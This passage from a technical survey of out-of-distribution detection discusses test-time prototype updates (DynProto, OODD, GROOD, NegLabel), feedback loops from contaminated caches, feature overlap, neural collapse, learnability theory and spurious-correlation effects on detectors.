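The simplest update is a moving average like CIDER's, applied to every accepted input. But CIDER's training images have correct labels, whereas a deployed classifier has only its own predictions. If the detector accepts a fox as a dog, the dog prototype moves toward foxes, and the detector becomes more likely to accept the next fox.

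Balachandran found little benefit in updating prototypes while the classifier is in use. Adding thousands of correctly identified familiar inputs to the stored embeddings changed the AUROC by less than half a point. When the detector selected the additions itself, from streams where OOD inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the total, the AUROC fell by 2.6 points on average.

A few wrong entries can do more damage than that. *When More References Hurt* (2026) describes a steel-defect detector that compares image patches with 51,200 stored patches of defect-free steel. Replacing 256 of these, or 0.5%, with patches that show defects lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 26%. Stored examples are probably more vulnerable than averages, because one stored defect can make similar defects look normal. The same 0.5% would move a class average only 0.5% of the way toward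 the wrong entries.

Wrong entries don't always accumulate. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) adapts a classifier using a small memory of examples for each class. In one test, every example in every memory initially belonged to the wrong class. As the classifier processed more images, the share of correct entries rose to 66% with one network and 73% with another, so more than a quarter were still wrong in both cases.

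*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) addresses a similar problem more cautiously. Its method stores one image per class and regularly reclassifies them. If the adapted network has started to assign these images to only a few classes, the method restores the original network settings and the original images.

### Stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs

Before deployment, an engineer has no examples of unfamiliar inputs from which to compute a prototype. *GROOD* (El Araby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) creates an artificial one from the training images. It takes an image's output from an early layer, mixes it in equal parts with the average early-layer output of the class that the network ranks second for that image, and runs the mixture through the remaining layers. The OOD prototype is the average of the resulting embeddings.

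GROOD then applies a softmax to the negative distances from an embedding h to all the prototypes, including the OOD prototype p. This gives a probability P_ood that the input is OOD. The score uses a gradient, which records how the loss for a known class would change if p moved slightly:

g(h) = P_ood(h) · (h − p) / ‖h − p‖

The gradient has length P_ood and points from the OOD prototype to the embedding. GROOD computes this gradient for every training image and scores a new input by the distance from its gradient to the nearest training gradient.

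Suppose the classifier has only a dog class. An ordinary dog at a distance of 1 from the dog prototype and 5 from the OOD prototype has a P_ood of 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 0.02. A fox at a distance of 4 from the dog prototype and 3 from the OOD prototype has a P_ood of 0.73. If all training gradients have lengths of about 0.02, the fox's gradient is at least 0.71 away from every one of them.

The gradient score matters more than the artificial prototype's exact position. On CIFAR-10, plain distance to an OOD prototype gave a near-OOD AUROC of 80%, and the full method gave 91%. El Araby and colleagues also tested how much better the method would work with real OOD images, and the table gives the near-OOD AUROC.

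| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| GROOD, artificial prototype | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| GROOD, prototype from other OOD datasets | 82.1% | 79.0% |
| GROOD, prototype from 100 images of the OOD test set | 85.5% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, real images from the wrong OOD datasets were hardly better than artificial ones, but 100 images of the right kind raised the AUROC by 12 points. The artificial prototype did better on far-OOD inputs, with an AUROC of 84.4% on CIFAR-100 (baseline 77.8%) and 94.8% on ImageNet (baseline 85.2%).

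Vision-language models also allow words to serve as prototypes of unfamiliar inputs. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegLabel, which starts with tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and keeps the 10,000 whose text embeddings lie farthest from the names of the known classes. It measures how far a word is from the class names by the fifth percentile of its distances to them, so that one odd class name can't rule out a useful word.

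For an image embedding v, the score is the share of similarity that goes to the known classes:

S(v) = A / (A + B)

A is the sum of exp(cos(v, t)/τ) over the text embeddings t of the class names, and B is the same sum over the negative labels. Because A includes all the known classes, an image of a husky that resembles both "husky" and "malamute" still scores high.

Adding negative labels covers more kinds of unfamiliar input but also raises the chance that one matches a familiar image. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by dividing the labels into groups, scoring the input with each group and averaging the scores. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that rules of thumb for choosing negative labels still deal poorly with labels that match familiar images.

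With ImageNet as the known data, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 25.4% over four far-OOD datasets. In the comparison in *DynProto*, its fixed words worked less well on near-OOD images, and it missed 70% of those in NINCO and 86% of those in SSB-hard. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it missed 81% of house numbers, probably because few words describe a picture of a digit.

### DynProto

DynProto collects its OOD prototypes from the inputs it receives in use. It uses unfamiliar inputs that are easy to detect to help catch similar ones that are harder to detect. Suppose a cat-dog classifier receives many foxes and labels them all "dog". Some look odd enough for an ordinary detector to flag. If the others have embeddings close to those of the flagged foxes, DynProto can flag them too. The method doesn't retrain the network.

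1. Average the training embeddings of each class to get the known-class prototypes.
2. For the first five batches of 512 inputs, score each input with an existing detector, such as the softmax baseline. Treat it as a probable OOD input if it scores below 95% of the training images.
3. Store the embedding of each probable OOD input in a cache for the class that the network predicts. Each cache holds 30 embeddings, and a new one replaces the oldest.
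4. Cluster the embeddings in each cache and average every cluster to get an OOD prototype.
5. Score new inputs against both kinds of prototype.
6. After the first five batches, use this new score to decide which inputs to store.

The score is NegLabel's formula with image prototypes in place of words and an extra weight K on the OOD term:

S(v) = A / (A + K·B), with K = 5

For the sixth step, DynProto sets a new storage threshold for every batch. It chooses the value that splits the batch's scores into two groups with the least variation within each.

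The table compares average FPR95 over six OOD datasets, four far and two near, with ImageNet as the known data.

| Network | DynProto | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.5% | 37.5% |
| CLIP | 21.1% | 33.7% |

With CLIP, DynProto missed 38% of SSB-hard images, compared with 71% for the best competitor. This near-OOD gain is much larger than the elaborate training methods achieved on CIFAR-100, although DynProto had the advantage of seeing the test inputs. The paper's abstract gives the average AUROC gain with CLIP as 4.70 points, but the figures in its results table give 3.69.

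Most of the gain comes from storing test inputs rather than clustering them. On the near-OOD sets, the existing detector alone had an FPR95 of 84.7%. Using every cached embedding as its own prototype lowered this to 48.1%, and clustering the embeddings lowered it further to 44.3%. On the far-OOD sets, clustering reduced the FPR95 by only 0.3 points.

### OODD's dynamic dictionary

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also stores suspicious test inputs, but it keeps individual embeddings in one dictionary for all classes. An input's score is its cosine similarity to the k-th closest training example minus its similarity to the fifth closest dictionary entry. If a fox has a similarity of 0.8 to the training dogs and 0.9 to stored foxes, its score is −0.1, while a dog with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.5.

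The dictionary holds up to 512 entries for CIFAR-100 and 2,048 for ImageNet. When it is full, a new input replaces the most familiar-looking entry, but only if the input looks less familiar than that entry. To steady the first scores, OODD fills the dictionary in advance with crops of training images that the classifier recognises poorly.

On CIFAR-100, OODD had a far-OOD FPR95 of 24.7%, compared with 53.7% for the k-NN score. On near-OOD inputs, its FPR95 was 57.0%, slightly worse than the 55.5% from using the largest logit as the score. OODD also did worse than the largest logit on ImageNet's near-OOD sets, with an AUROC of 72.7% compared with 76.5%. In the *DynProto* comparison with a ResNet-50, OODD's average FPR95 was 43.7%, about 15 points worse than DynProto's.

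### Whether unfamiliar inputs cluster

Both methods work only if new unfamiliar inputs resemble earlier ones. The *DynProto* paper tests this by splitting the OOD images that the network assigns to each class into low-scoring images, which are easy to detect, and high-scoring ones. For most classes, the low-scoring images were more similar to the high-scoring ones than to real images of the class.

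El Araby and colleagues, in contrast, describe OOD embeddings as more dispersed than familiar ones. The two observations are compatible, because OOD images can be scattered overall while those the network misclassifies as dogs resemble one another. But an OOD test set usually has a common theme, such as plants, textures or scenes, so its images are probably more alike than the unfamiliar inputs a deployed classifier receives. An input unlike any earlier one has no stored neighbours, so DynProto can flag it only if it lies far enough from the known classes.

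### Order of arrival

Most tests shuffle familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. Yang, Zhu and colleagues also presented three OOD datasets one after another, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. The table gives the FPR95 for each dataset by its place in the sequence.

| OOD dataset | First | Second | Third | No dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 35.3% | 42.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Places365 | 50.6% | 53.6% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
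| SVHN | 8.1% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 51.8% |

The dictionary helped at every position in the sequence, but less for datasets that came later. A plausible explanation, from the *DynProto* paper, is that a rule that keeps the least familiar-looking entries can fill the dictionary with early inputs that later ones rarely displace. DynProto instead replaces the oldest entry, which gave a higher AUROC in all the sequences tested. The drawback is that the detector discards older entries, so a kind of input that returns after a long absence may have to fill the caches again.

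Other methods have been tested on more extreme orders. *TINS* (2026), which learns negative labels from test images, had an average FPR95 of 3.6% when all familiar images came first and 5.6% when all OOD images did. An earlier method of this type had 4.1% and 9.1%. The order clearly mattered, but both methods did far better than NegLabel, which had 25.4%. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) moves class prototypes during use and reports that its method is robust to the same two orders. *TTL* (2026) acknowledges that order inevitably affects such methods, but tests it with three random shuffles, which is a weak test because every shuffle mixes the two kinds of input evenly.

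*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studied methods that adjust the network itself. Long runs of OOD batches caused only minor declines in accuracy and detection. But the networks became more confident about OOD inputs as they adapted, which makes those inputs harder to distinguish from familiar ones.

### Rare unfamiliar inputs

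The share of OOD inputs has a much larger effect than their order. The *DynProto* paper varied it with ImageNet as the known data and Textures as the OOD set, and obtained these FPR95 values:

| Familiar to OOD inputs | NegLabel | DynProto | DynProto with added noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1 | 44.4% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| 100 to 1 | 43.8% | 29.2% | 25.4% |
| 50 to 1 | 44.1% | 15.9% | 14.0% |
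| 1 to 1 | 42.1% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 1 to 100 | 58.8% | 4.1% | 4.3% |

DynProto misses about 6% of OOD inputs when they are as common as familiar ones and 67% when they make up one input in 500. The second mixture is probably more realistic for many deployments. The paper attributes the higher miss rate to a lack of varied OOD examples in the caches. The last column suggests that familiar images stored by mistake are also a large part of the problem. Random noise adds no examples of textures, but it scores so low that it pulls down the storage threshold and keeps familiar images out of the caches.

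DynProto's storage rule makes such mistakes likely. In the first five batches, about 5% of familiar images fall below its threshold and enter the caches. If half of a batch of 512 is OOD, about 13 familiar images are stored with up to 256 OOD ones. If 1% of the batch is OOD, about 25 familiar images are stored with at most five OOD ones, so at least 80% of the stored inputs are mistakes. The later rule splits every batch into two groups, so it produces a lower group even when the batch contains no OOD inputs.

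### How early mistakes spread

A small example shows how one mistake leads to others. Suppose embeddings have length one and differ only in angle. The dog prototype is at 0 degrees, foxes are at about 60, and the detector flags any input closer to the OOD prototype than to the dog prototype. With one fox in the cache, the OOD prototype is at 60 degrees and the boundary is halfway, at 30. Now suppose the first detector has also stored three blurred dogs at 25 degrees, and the clustering step puts all four embeddings in one cluster.

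| Embeddings in the cache | OOD prototype | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Fox at 60° | 60° | 30° |
| Fox and three blurred dogs at 25° | 33.5° | 16.8° |
| The same, and a dog at 20° | 30.8° | 15.4° |
| The same, and a dog at 16° | 28.3° | 14.1° |

The three mistakes move the boundary so far that the detector flags a dog at 20 degrees and stores it. Storing that dog moves the boundary again, so the detector flags a dog at 16 degrees that it would have accepted one step earlier. If the engineer lowers the threshold to stop the false alarms, the detector starts to accept foxes.

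Balachandran gives a mathematical account of this loop. Let ρ be the share of wrong entries in an OOD dictionary, and suppose the probability that the next entry is wrong is a + bρ. The share then settles where the two are equal:

ρ = a / (1 − b)

If a = 0.045, then 4.5% of entries are wrong at the start. That share settles at 9% if b = 0.5 and at 90% if b = 0.95, which is roughly the value that Balachandran measured.

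In the experiments, when OOD inputs made up 1% of the stream and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the dictionary's entries were familiar inputs after a few batches. The AUROC fell in all 96 settings, by up to 41 points. The average drop over all bursty streams with at most 10% OOD inputs was 16.3 points, and 11.4 points in a repetition with new random seeds.

These detectors stored a fixed fraction of every batch, so they had to store some inputs wrongly when a batch contained no OOD inputs. Balachandran links the high value of b to this rule. OODD admits inputs by a different rule, so its losses could be smaller, but Yang, Zhu and colleagues found that familiar inputs accumulate and detection declines when the dictionary is very large. The *DynProto* paper reports one test of a contaminated start, in which 800 embeddings of cropped training images raised the average FPR95 from 21.1% to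 22.5%. The effect is mild, but the caches can hold 30,000 embeddings, and the test doesn't cover rare OOD inputs that arrive in bursts.

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, stores inputs based on how they compare with a fixed set of familiar examples, not with the dictionary. An early mistake therefore can't make the next one more likely, and the share of wrong entries never exceeded 11.1%. WARDEN still ranks inputs by the original, fixed score, so its AUROC is the same as without updates. The dictionary serves only as a second check, which didn't improve detection either. The method prevents the harm but doesn't provide the gains that motivate OODD and DynProto.

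### Validating a detector that changes

When engineers validate a detector on test data, the error rates they measure apply only to the prototypes it had at the time. After an update, the same image can get a different score. Two hospitals that install identical copies of DynProto will soon have different detectors, because their patients differ. In the OODD experiment, the FPR95 for house numbers was either 8% or 19%, depending only on which datasets came before.

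Updates also undermine the third premise, that a threshold set on known data will keep giving a usable error rate. In DynProto's formula, every new OOD prototype adds to B. Suppose a familiar image has A = 100 and each OOD prototype adds 0.1 to B. With 20 prototypes, the image's score is 100 / (100 + 5 × 2) = 0.91. With 200, it is 0.50, although neither the image nor the network has changed. FPR95 does not show this drift, because researchers set its threshold after the test, using the test's familiar images.

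Unlabelled inputs aren't always enough to determine which kind of update is right. Balachandran proves this by constructing two situations that produce identical streams. In one, the familiar inputs have drifted, and an engineer should move the class prototypes. In the other, OOD inputs that look exactly like unusual familiar ones have entered the stream, and the engineer should build OOD prototypes. The engineer needs labels for some of the inputs to tell the two situations apart.

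An engineer can validate the update rule by running it on many streams with different orders and mixtures of inputs, including long periods with no OOD inputs. The engineer can also keep the original detector running and let the updated one only add alarms. The combined system then catches every input that the original would have caught, so the original's validated miss rate remains an upper limit for the kinds of input in the validation data. False alarms can still increase, but reviewers will notice them, unlike misses, because they review only the flagged inputs.

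## Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Moving or adding prototypes helps little when an unfamiliar input has almost the same embedding as inputs from a known class. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) to about 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. In a plot of the embeddings, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats.

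The network was still good at its own task. Fur and legs, which dogs also have, are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck. Learning to distinguish cats from dogs would hardly have reduced the training loss. Ordinary training therefore does nothing to ensure the first premise, that the embedding places unfamiliar inputs away from the known classes.

### What distance measures

A prototype detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, but its users want to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. Bayes' rule shows what they would need:

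p(OOD | x) = p(x | OOD) · p(OOD) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the density of the input x among everything the classifier receives, and p(x | OOD) is its density among unfamiliar inputs alone. Prototypes computed from training data describe only the familiar inputs, so they provide no information about p(x | OOD).

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the AUROC for two positions of the prototype, and also covers the case where the unfamiliar inputs have a mean of −2.

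| Prototype | Unfamiliar mean 2 | Unfamiliar mean −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the true mean | 86% | 86% |
| −10 | 92% | 8% |

A prototype at −10 describes the familiar inputs very badly, but it detects unfamiliar inputs around 2 better than the class mean does. It fails if the unfamiliar inputs lie on the other side of the mean. The class mean is the better choice for an engineer who doesn't know which side they will be on, although it isn't the best detector in either case.

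### Overlapping features

A detector can fail because the embedding lacks the necessary information or because the detector uses it badly. To separate the two causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has such training data. They tested the oracle on new images, using four networks trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from three OOD datasets: Textures, the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which uses classes from ImageNet's larger collection outside the usual 1,000.

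On the harder datasets, even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error (1 minus the oracle's AUROC) irreducible for any detector that uses the same features.

That claim is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier is not the best possible detector. In the example above, suppose half the unfamiliar inputs centre on 2 and half on −2. No linear classifier can then exceed an AUROC of 50%, while scoring inputs by their distance from 0 still gives 86%. Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a "proxy" for the best possible performance. It is probably a good proxy in practice, since unfamiliar images rarely surround the familiar ones so symmetrically.

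The error also depends on which network and which layer are used. If a fox and a dog have identical embeddings just before the final layer, every score computed from those embeddings is the same for both. An earlier layer may still represent them differently, which is one reason to combine layers as Gul and colleagues do.

### Irrelevant features

Even when the embedding contains the difference, a detector has to find it among hundreds of directions. Suppose familiar embeddings vary independently in each direction with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar ones differ only by a shift of 2 in the first direction. Mahalanobis distance weights every direction equally here, and its AUROC falls as the number of directions grows.

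| Directions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The shift is the same in every row, but random variation in the other directions hides it.

Li and colleagues measured this effect on the same four ImageNet networks. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, to familiar and unfamiliar embeddings together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the highest AUROC for each OOD dataset. Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, so most of their avoidable error came from irrelevant directions.

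An engineer can't simply copy this selection, because choosing the directions requires the unfamiliar images. The chosen directions also transfer poorly to other datasets. For the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that worked well for ImageNet-OOD made Mahalanobis distance much worse at detecting images from Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to remove irrelevant directions using familiar data alone, helped the transformers little or not at all.

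Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, had more success without unfamiliar images. They computed the leading directions from training embeddings only and kept enough of them to preserve most of the variance, which improved several detectors. One can therefore identify some useless directions from familiar data, though not the best set for every kind of unfamiliar input.

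In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap between the information in a network and what detectors can use. He trained document classifiers, leaving out one document type each time. For each document, he took 77 measurements of how the network's embedding changed when he switched off parts of the network. The table compares Mahalanobis distance on those measurements with a linear classifier that was also trained on labelled examples of the missing type.

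| Missing document type | Mahalanobis AUROC | Linear classifier with OOD labels |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Form | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| Résumé | 88.8% | 99.2% |
| Scientific | 81.8% | 95.9% |

The gap is 7 to 14 points, but the detector still does far better here than on the dogs. A text classifier trained on newsgroup posts was a harder case. When the missing group was about Macintosh hardware, every detector that used only familiar data scored between 51% and 60%, while the linear classifier reached 88%. The posts could be told apart, but the familiar data gave no indication of which difference mattered.

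### Neural collapse

Part of the explanation may lie in what happens late in training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that engineers keep training after they already classify almost every training image correctly. Across seven datasets and three families of networks, they observed four changes:

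- The embeddings of each class shrink toward their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles.
- The weights of the final layer line up with the class means.
- The network's label becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The class means approach the evenly spaced arrangement that Zou and colleagues impose with DHE before training. With three classes, the means end up 120 degrees apart in a plane, even if the embedding has 512 dimensions.

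This geometry suits prototypes well. If each class has shrunk to a small cluster, one average describes it, so lapdogs and wolfhounds no longer need separate prototypes. The final layer and the nearest prototype also agree on the label, so an image labelled "cat" can't pass the check by lying close to the dog prototype. Several detectors use this geometry directly, including *NECO* (2023) and *MahaVar* (2026).

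The same process can remove information about new classes. A network that maps every dog to nearly the same point has discarded most of the differences between breeds, and some of those differences might have distinguished a fox from a dog. But neural collapse describes training images, and it doesn't determine where the network will map a fox. It may not even describe new images of known classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 whose features had collapsed on CIFAR-10 training images did not show the same collapse on test images. This is another reason to set thresholds on images held out from training.

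There is evidence that collapse helps detection overall. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse detected unfamiliar images better (correlation 0.77) but were worse starting points for learning to classify those images (correlation −0.60).

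These two results are compatible. An embedding has to separate foxes from rabbits to classify new images of them, but it only has to separate both from cats and dogs to detect them. Tighter clusters leave more room around the known classes, even as the embedding loses detail about everything else. The comparison is limited, however, because deeper layers differ in more than their degree of collapse, and Harun and colleagues used a score computed from logits rather than a distance to prototypes.

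### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

The loss of information should be worst when all the training images come from one domain. If every training image is an X-ray, the classifier has no use for features that distinguish X-rays from other pictures. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that training removes such features from the embedding completely under two idealized assumptions: training keeps only the information needed to predict the labels, and the features of the domain are independent of those that separate the classes.

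Real networks lose less than this. In the paper's most striking example, networks trained on medical images missed 53% of handwritten digits. That is poor for such different images, but a detector with no information would miss about 95% at the usual threshold. The proof also concerns information in the training data, and doesn't show how a network responds to inputs from other sources.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, largely the same team measured the loss on eight single-domain datasets by calculating the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings vary. For six datasets, the rank was close to the number of classes, although the embeddings had 2,048 dimensions. The other two, with photographs of rocks and of waste, had far higher ranks, probably because images within each class varied so much.

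The paper also proves that nearest-neighbour scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs must be close together if both kinds lie almost entirely in the class directions and look similar there. AUROC can still be high in that case, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If familiar inputs have distances between 0.010 and 0.011 and unfamiliar ones between 0.012 and 0.013, the AUROC is 100%. In the networks with severe collapse, unfamiliar inputs extended farther outside the class directions than familiar ones in 28 of 30 tests, so some of the signal for telling them apart remained.

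Mahalanobis distance can amplify such a signal. Suppose familiar embeddings have a variance of 0.0001 in some direction, and an unfamiliar one deviates from their mean by 0.1, or ten standard deviations. This adds 0.1²/0.0001 = 100 to the squared distance. But engineers often add a constant to the variances to make the covariance matrix easier to invert. With a constant of 0.1, the same deviation adds only about 0.1, so the signal disappears.

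The useful directions therefore depend on the kind of unfamiliar input. Images from another domain can differ from the training data in directions in which those data barely vary. Ren and colleagues found that new classes resembling the known ones differ in the directions with the most variance. Li and colleagues' results with a ResNet-50 are consistent with this. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted the familiar data less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Giving more weight to the directions that help with one kind of unfamiliar input can hurt detection of the other.

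Pretraining the network on varied images doesn't remove this conflict. The next table gives the FPR95 from *Domain Feature Collapse* for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the single domain and for DINOv2 used without fine-tuning.

| Network | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 0.9% | 79.7% |

A detector using DINOv2's embedding catches almost every image from another domain but misses four in five images of new classes within the domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore run two detectors in sequence. The first flags images from other domains with a nearest-neighbour check on DINOv2's embedding, using a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. The second uses the classifier's own embedding to look for new classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* instead trains the classifier to reproduce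 part of DINOv2's embedding, which avoids running a second network after deployment. On images from other domains, this training lowered the average FPR95 by 11.6 points for Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 points for k-NN.

### What can be proved about OOD detection

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 paper on whether any algorithm can learn detection from familiar data alone. It defines a situation as a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar one and the proportion of each. Detection is learnable for a set of situations if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error in all of them as its training data grow.

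The first proof shows that no algorithm can learn detection if it must work in every possible situation, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. In an extreme case, pictures of foxes look exactly like pictures of dogs. If foxes make up 1% of the inputs, the best detector accepts everything and is wrong 1% of the time, but if they make up 99%, the best detector rejects everything. The training data contain only dogs in both cases, so an algorithm can't tell which detector to choose.

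Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the available classifiers have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) and can accept infinitely many inputs. Roughly speaking, a finite training set leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs may lie in any of them. Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible 32 × 32 colour images has about 7,400 digits, so the condition gives an engineer little practical assurance.

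Fang and colleagues also show that, if there are only finitely many familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single classifier can come close to the lowest possible error both on inputs from it and on every unfamiliar distribution that may accompany it. They conclude that far-OOD images with clearly different content and style can meet this condition, but that no one should expect a detector that works everywhere.

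Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic. They show that several negative results become positive if a uniform guarantee, where one number of training examples must be enough for every case, is replaced with a weaker non-uniform one, where the number can depend on the case. An engineer who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell from a non-uniform guarantee how many examples are enough.

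These theorems address a different problem from the dog example. They concern what the best algorithm could learn from unlimited familiar data, whereas Li and colleagues examine embeddings that ordinary classifier training has already produced. A negative theorem about every possible situation doesn't imply that a particular detector will fail on the inputs a hospital or factory is likely to receive.

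### How far the critique reaches

Larger networks with more varied training data reduce the overlap because they learn features that a small classifier doesn't need. Li and colleagues tested 12 networks of different sizes. The share of ImageNet-OOD images that the largest-logit score missed fell from 80% for a ResNet-50 to 45% for the largest version of DINOv2, released in 2023. Some overlap remained, since the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still below 95% for that DINOv2 model. Newer networks may do better, but Li and colleagues describe progress with size on this test as extremely slow.

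Some of the apparent progress also comes from networks that had already been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar images. Several of the best networks were trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, and their results rose sharply without a matching rise in ordinary accuracy. Such a network can be useful to an engineer who expects those objects, but its score is weak evidence of how well it detects objects that are new to the whole system.

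A second reply is that a detector needs to handle only the inputs it is likely to receive. A food-sorting machine may encounter stones and gloves but hardly ever a zebra. Li and colleagues partly accept this point. They consider it natural to train a classifier with an extra class for "anything else", provided the examples in that class represent what will arrive later. But they doubt that engineers can meet this condition in open settings such as autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar objects differ each time.

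Their central criticism holds despite these replies. An input close to a prototype has the features a network uses to separate its classes, but an input from a new class can have them too. Their broader claim, that using such classifiers for OOD detection is "a wholly misspecified enterprise", is stronger than the evidence supports. Balachandran's detectors found missing document types with an AUROC of 82% to 91% using familiar data alone. The first premise can therefore be true of a network for one kind of unfamiliar input and false for another.

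An engineer can test whether the embedding distinguishes familiar inputs from the kinds of unfamiliar input that seem likely, by collecting a sample of the unfamiliar ones and training a simple classifier to separate the two groups' embeddings. If that classifier fails, the engineer probably needs a different layer or network, because a new distance formula is unlikely to separate the two groups either. If it succeeds where the prototype detector fails, the embedding is adequate and the problem is the detector's score. Either result applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input in the sample.

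## Prototypes distorted by the training data

A detector can fail even with a good embedding if its prototypes are in the wrong places. The argument's second premise, that prototypes represent their classes faithfully, can be false because an average includes whatever the training images of a class have in common. If most pictures of waterbirds show them over water, the waterbird prototype partly represents water. The detector then treats an empty lake as familiar and a waterbird on land as unfamiliar. The link between waterbirds and water is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but isn't part of what makes a bird a waterbird.

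Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for no bird. The second runs from 2 for open water to −2 for dry land. Of 20 waterbirds in the training data, 18 are on water at (1, 2), one is on land at (1, −2) and one is on a muddy shore at (1, −0.4). The landbirds are the mirror image, with 18 at (−1, −2), one at (−1, 2) and one at (−1, 0.4). The class means are (1, 1.68) and (−1, −1.68).

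An empty lake at (0, 2) is 1.05 from the waterbird prototype, while the waterbird on land is 2.03 from its nearest prototype, that of the landbirds. Because the lake is closer to a prototype than the bird is, no distance threshold accepts the bird and rejects the lake. If half the waterbirds were on land and half on water, their prototype would be at (1, 0), which is 2 from both kinds of waterbird and 2.24 from the lake. A threshold between those distances would accept both kinds of waterbird and reject the lake.

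People can also defeat distance scores by deliberately altering inputs, but a distorted prototype causes errors on ordinary ones.

### Backgrounds and missed inputs

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured the problem with Waterbirds, a dataset that combines pictures of birds with separate photographs of backgrounds. They trained a ResNet-18 on versions in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds appeared on the matching background. At 50%, the background does not help predict the bird. They then tested a logit-based detector on landscapes without birds and on three sets of unrelated images. The table gives the FPR95.

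| Birds on matching background | Empty landscapes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The rise from 60% to 74% for landscapes is uncertain, because the results varied by about 12 points across only four runs. The effect on unrelated images is clearer, because the miss rate more than doubled on all three sets. The network labelled 94% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 81% of the land scenes "landbird", so it was clearly relying on the background.

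Mahalanobis distance detected unrelated images much better than the softmax baseline did, but landscapes only slightly better. With 70% of the birds on matching backgrounds, it missed 0.8% of the unrelated images and 69% of the landscapes, while the baseline missed 48% and 75%. An engineer who tested this detector only on unrelated images would not find out that it misses most landscapes.

Distance to the class mean can also reveal the problem before deployment. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) shows that when a spurious feature is strong enough, the training images unusually far from their class mean are the minority that lack it. For example, if most circles in a dataset are red, the purple circles lie unusually far from the mean for circles. An engineer can therefore check whether the training images farthest from their class mean share a feature, such as a land background.

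### SPROD

Zohrabi and colleagues presented SPROD, a post-hoc method for this problem, at NeurIPS 2025. It needs class labels but no background labels, and it has no settings to tune.

1. Scale every training embedding to length one and average each class to get the initial prototypes.
2. Classify the training images by their nearest prototype. Within each class, compute one prototype from the correctly classified images and another for each wrong class to which images were assigned.
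3. Reassign each image to the nearest prototype of its own class, then recompute the averages once.

The score is the distance to the nearest final prototype. The second step assumes that a waterbird misclassified as a landbird probably shares a spurious feature with landbirds, such as a land background.

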